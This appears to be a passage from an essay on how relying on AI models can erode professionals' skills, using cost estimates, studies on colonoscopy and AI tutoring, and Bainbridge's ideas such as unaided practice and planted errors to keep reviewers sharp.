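Losing skill can even make a model look more useful. Suppose the professional also makes mistakes, and as her skill fades, the share of her unaided tasks with an undetected mistake rises from 10% to 20%. With a model that is right 80% of the time, her average time per task, counting the harm from errors as added minutes, rises from 400 minutes to 634. Without the model, it rises from 808 minutes to 1,212. The model now appears to save her 578 minutes per task instead of 408, although she does worse with it than she used to.

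Budzyń and colleagues suspect that something similar has affected trials of AI in colonoscopy. In their data, AI seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% when compared with examinations done without it in the same months, but detection was higher before AI arrived. A fair test of augmentation would compare people who use a model with similar people who have never come to depend on one.

### When losing a skill does no harm

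People have given up many skills to machines without much regret. Few accountants now add long columns of figures by hand, and Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software freed professionals to look for better bookkeeping and tax strategies. If language models are like calculators, losing practice at a skill just means that people have moved on to more valuable work.

This reply is convincing for tasks on which the machine has passed the replacement threshold. An accountant doesn't need to be good at catching a calculator's addition mistakes, because it makes hardly any. The reply is much less convincing for a model that is reliable enough to use but not to leave unchecked, which in the table above is the range between 74% and 96%. The arrangement works in that range only if the person can catch the model's mistakes, and someone who loses her skill can no longer do that.

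People who rely on a model can also safely lose skills they don't need for checking its answers. A lawyer can look up a citation without remembering the case, and a programmer who has forgotten some of a language's syntax may still recognise a badly designed program. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI query or a web search. Relying on a model is riskiest when the only way to check an answer is to reason through the problem, as with a diagnosis or a strategic judgement.

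Better design can preserve learning too. The strongest evidence is the tutor in the Turkish school, which used the same model as the ordinary chatbot but largely avoided the harm. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without help, and how much they learned did not differ significantly from those with human tutors' hints.

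These results support giving hints and explanations, but they are weaker support for advising people to always attempt an answer first. *Augmentation or erosion* recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting AI, but presents this as part of a conceptual framework, not as a tested finding. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people with the highest average score let the assistant write the code first and then asked about it. Two people are too few to be conclusive, but working to understand the answer may matter more than attempting it first.

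Professionals who want to save time can't make a full attempt at every task, but they could do some tasks without the model. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant themselves for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. In the running example, with a model that is right 80% of the time, doing one task in 20 without it would add an average of about three and a half minutes per task. If this kept the professional catching 80% of bad outputs instead of 50%, it would save an average of about 218 minutes per task. Nobody knows whether one task in 20 would be enough, but even one in five would add only about 14 minutes per task.

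An employer could also plant known errors among a model's outputs. Reviewers would get practice at catching errors, and the employer could measure how many they miss. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers soon afterwards which errors were planted should reduce this loss of trust.
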